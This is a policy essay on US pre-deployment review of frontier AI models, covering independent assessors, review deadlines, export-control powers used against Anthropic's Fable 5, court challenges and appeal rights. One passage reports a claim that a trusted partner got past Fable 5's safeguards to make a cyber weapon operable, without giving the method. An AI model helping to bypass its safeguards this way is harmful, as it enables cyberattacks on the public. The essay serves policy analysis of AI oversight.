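The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors, because the NSA's director both helps to set the threshold and applies it. Universities, non-profits or companies run these centres for the government. The Federation's candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The centres' agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they approve cloud services that outside assessors have examined.

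This would make the assessors independent of the developers but much less independent of the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* explains that each centre must have a long-term strategic relationship with the agency that sponsors it. That relationship helps a centre learn what its sponsor needs, but also gives it a reason to be lenient about the sponsor's mistakes. The NSA, part of the Defense Department, sponsors one of the Federation's candidates, the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses. A centre with a different sponsor would be a better check. The Federation also chose its candidates for their work on AI and cybersecurity, so assessing biological risk would need other centres, perhaps some of the Energy Department's laboratories.

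The Federation concedes that an assessor would add time and cost, but thinks this is manageable because the centres already have contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. If setting up access took five days and the agencies wanted a week to read the assessor's report, 18 of the 30 days would be left for testing. SecureBio's computer-based biology tests of GPT-6.2 Astra took 18 days, so tests of that kind would just about fit.

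### When does the clock start, and what happens when it stops?

The order's 30 days are counted back from the developer's planned release of the model to trusted partners. "Up to" makes 30 days a maximum, so a developer that handed over its model ten days before that release would apparently comply. If the release were delayed, the window would move with it. The order doesn't specify what happens if the developer replaces the model with a better version on day 20.

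Under a workable rule, the review period would start once reviewers have both working access to the release version and the developer's own test results. Officials would have a few days to identify anything missing. Without that limit, they could postpone the start indefinitely by repeatedly requesting more documents.

De Mooy would have the model released when the review deadline passes unless the government invokes a defined legal power and states its reasons. US drug law applies a similar default to human testing but not to sales. A company may begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration orders a hold, which it must explain in writing. The company cannot sell the drug until the agency approves it.

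Congress has also switched from one default to the other for new chemicals. Under a 1976 law, a company could start making a new chemical after 90 days if the Environmental Protection Agency had not acted. Since 2016 the company has had to wait for the agency's finding, and the agency has often missed its 90-day deadline. CAISI, with a budget of $10 million, could easily develop a similar backlog if developers had to wait for its finding. If they could instead release a model once the deadline passed, a shortage of testers would mean that partly tested models reached the market.

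If the review deadline passes without a decision, the better default depends on what reviewers already know and whether a mistake can be reversed. Release seems reasonable for a closed model that scored well below the threshold in its developer's tests, since the developer can still withdraw it. Holding the model back is safer if it is already known to exceed the threshold or if the developer plans to publish its weights. In either case, officials could extend the deadline once, for a fixed period, with a named person signing the extension.

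In June, OpenAI acted as if restriction were already the default. The Center for American Progress quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying the company was working with the government to make GPT-5.6 generally available as fast as it could. In July, Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light".

### What officials can legally require

De Mooy notes that an executive order can direct federal agencies but can't create penalties or licensing duties for companies unless a statute already authorizes them. Most outcomes on De Mooy's list therefore depend on the developer's consent.

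| Outcome | Legal basis today | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | None needed | Officials could still restrict the model later |
| Proceed with conditions | The developer's agreement | The order has no penalty for breaking a promise |
| Limited deployment | The developer's agreement, or export licences for foreign users | Export law doesn't restrict sales to Americans at home |
| Delay for more evidence | The developer's agreement | The order gives no power to extend the 30 days |
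| Restriction | Export controls; possibly sanctions law or the Defense Production Act | Courts have not decided whether these cover online access to a model |

Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) notes that the order does not specify what happens to a developer that doesn't take part. Kessler suggested a possible consequence in July, when he told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the order's process.

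In June, Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for certain exports. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce uses these letters fairly regularly to restrict chip sales to particular customers in China, but this one was unprecedentedly broad. It applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026).

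The letter applied to all foreign nationals, but it cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China. It also cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on whether either one makes access to a model an export.

Handing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the US can count as an export. But someone using Fable 5 gets answers to questions without seeing the model's weights or code, and Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce could respond that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by training its own model on enough of the answers. According to the essay, this is unconvincing because the rules on releases to foreigners in the US exclude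 ready-to-run software, even though engineers can sometimes work out the source code from it.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government, arguing that weights are clearly technology and that some of a model's answers might count as information needed to develop controlled items such as attack software. But Rozenshtein notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, apparently because existing law did not clearly cover it.

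A company that could reliably sort its users by nationality might keep selling to Americans under such a letter, and the government would need some other power to stop it. The law might fit biological-weapons risk slightly better, since Just Security describes these letters as a tool for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction, but officials would still have to show that answering a question online is an export.

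#### Free speech and administrative law

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, argued in its lawsuit that the directive exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and other law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion also argued that Fable and its output are "informational materials", which Congress has protected from certain sanctions.

A free-speech claim has some precedent. In 2000, in a dispute over encryption exports, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. Judges might treat model weights differently because they are numbers that nobody reads, but a model's answers look much more like speech. If courts treated a model's release as speech, a 1965 Supreme Court ruling on film censorship could apply. It requires censors to decide quickly and to go to court themselves if they want to block a film. Applying the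 same rule to AI models would come close to making release the default.

Agencies usually have to take public comments before making a rule, and courts can overturn arbitrary decisions. The Export Control Reform Act exempts export controls from most of these requirements. A company challenging one would therefore probably have to show that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Legion's case ended after Anthropic restored access, so no court ruled on whether Commerce had done either in June, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion.

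### Executive discretion or a statute?

The best argument for discretion is that it lets officials act quickly. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, says that a trusted partner had shown how to get past Fable 5's safeguards and make a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Rozenshtein relays this account, in which the letter was a last resort. Anthropic says the bypass revealed only a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could find. If Sacks is right, making officials wait through months of public comment before acting would have been dangerous.

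Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* gives the government's legal argument that controls on dual-use technology exist for capabilities like these. Kessler told Congress that more regulation doesn't necessarily mean more national security.

These are good arguments for an emergency power, but not for leaving its use without rules. Kessler confirmed that the letter did not go through interagency review, although the State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export licence applications. The most drastic restriction so far therefore received less review than a routine licence application. Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies.

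Many who want Congress to act would keep the government's power to stop a model. The Center for American Progress would allow temporary restrictions, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic said on the day it received the letter that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a fair and transparent statutory process. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set the standards and the procedure.

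A statute would establish who has the power, but someone would still have to write the standards. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued in June that even the administration didn't seem to know which precautions would make it comfortable with releasing a model as capable as Mythos. Congress could give officials a deadline to decide which precautions are enough and require them to publish the answer.

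### Appeals and reports

De Mooy wants a developer to receive a written explanation of any restriction, with only narrow redactions. It should cover the evidence, the reasoning, the standard applied and how the developer can get the restriction lifted. De Mooy also wants the developer to be able to appeal to a different government authority, and describes these as minimum rights in other fields, including export controls. But export law is a poor model, because companies appeal the export bureau's decisions to the under secretary who runs it, currently Kessler. The June letter came from Kessler's superior, the Secretary of Commerce.

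Written reasons would have been especially useful in June, because Anthropic and the government disagreed about facts that a third party could have checked. Some of the evidence may be classified, but courts have dealt with that problem before. After a presidential order forced Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell wind farms near a Navy site, a federal appeals court held in 2014 that Ralls was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it.

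The right reviewer depends on the dispute. If a developer thinks testers miscounted, a second assessor could repeat the test within days, while a judge would have to rely on competing experts. If the developer thinks officials lack the legal power, it needs a court. Either appeal has to be fast. The controls on Anthropic lasted less than three weeks, so a month-long appeal would have ended too late to affect them.

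De Mooy's proposal also gives nobody a way to challenge a clearance, although a developer can challenge a restriction. Outsiders could hardly challenge a clearance without seeing the evidence, but a government scientist who thought a model dangerous could be allowed to record a dissent, which officials would have to send to Congress. Customers have no role either, although De Mooy notes that hospitals, banks and universities discovered in June that a government decision could cut off an important supplier without warning. They could at least receive notice and, where the danger allows, time to switch suppliers.

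Congress can receive classified material, so reports to its committees could include test results that the public can't see. De Mooy also asks for unclassified summaries, and for consequences if officials fail to report. Those officials would have to notify an inspector general or Congress and keep a public log of any extensions. If the failures continued, the review programme would expire unless Congress renewed it. The expiry clause is the most promising of these measures because it doesn't depend on officials policing themselves. But it would have to be in a statute, since a president could revoke it at any time if it were in an executive order.
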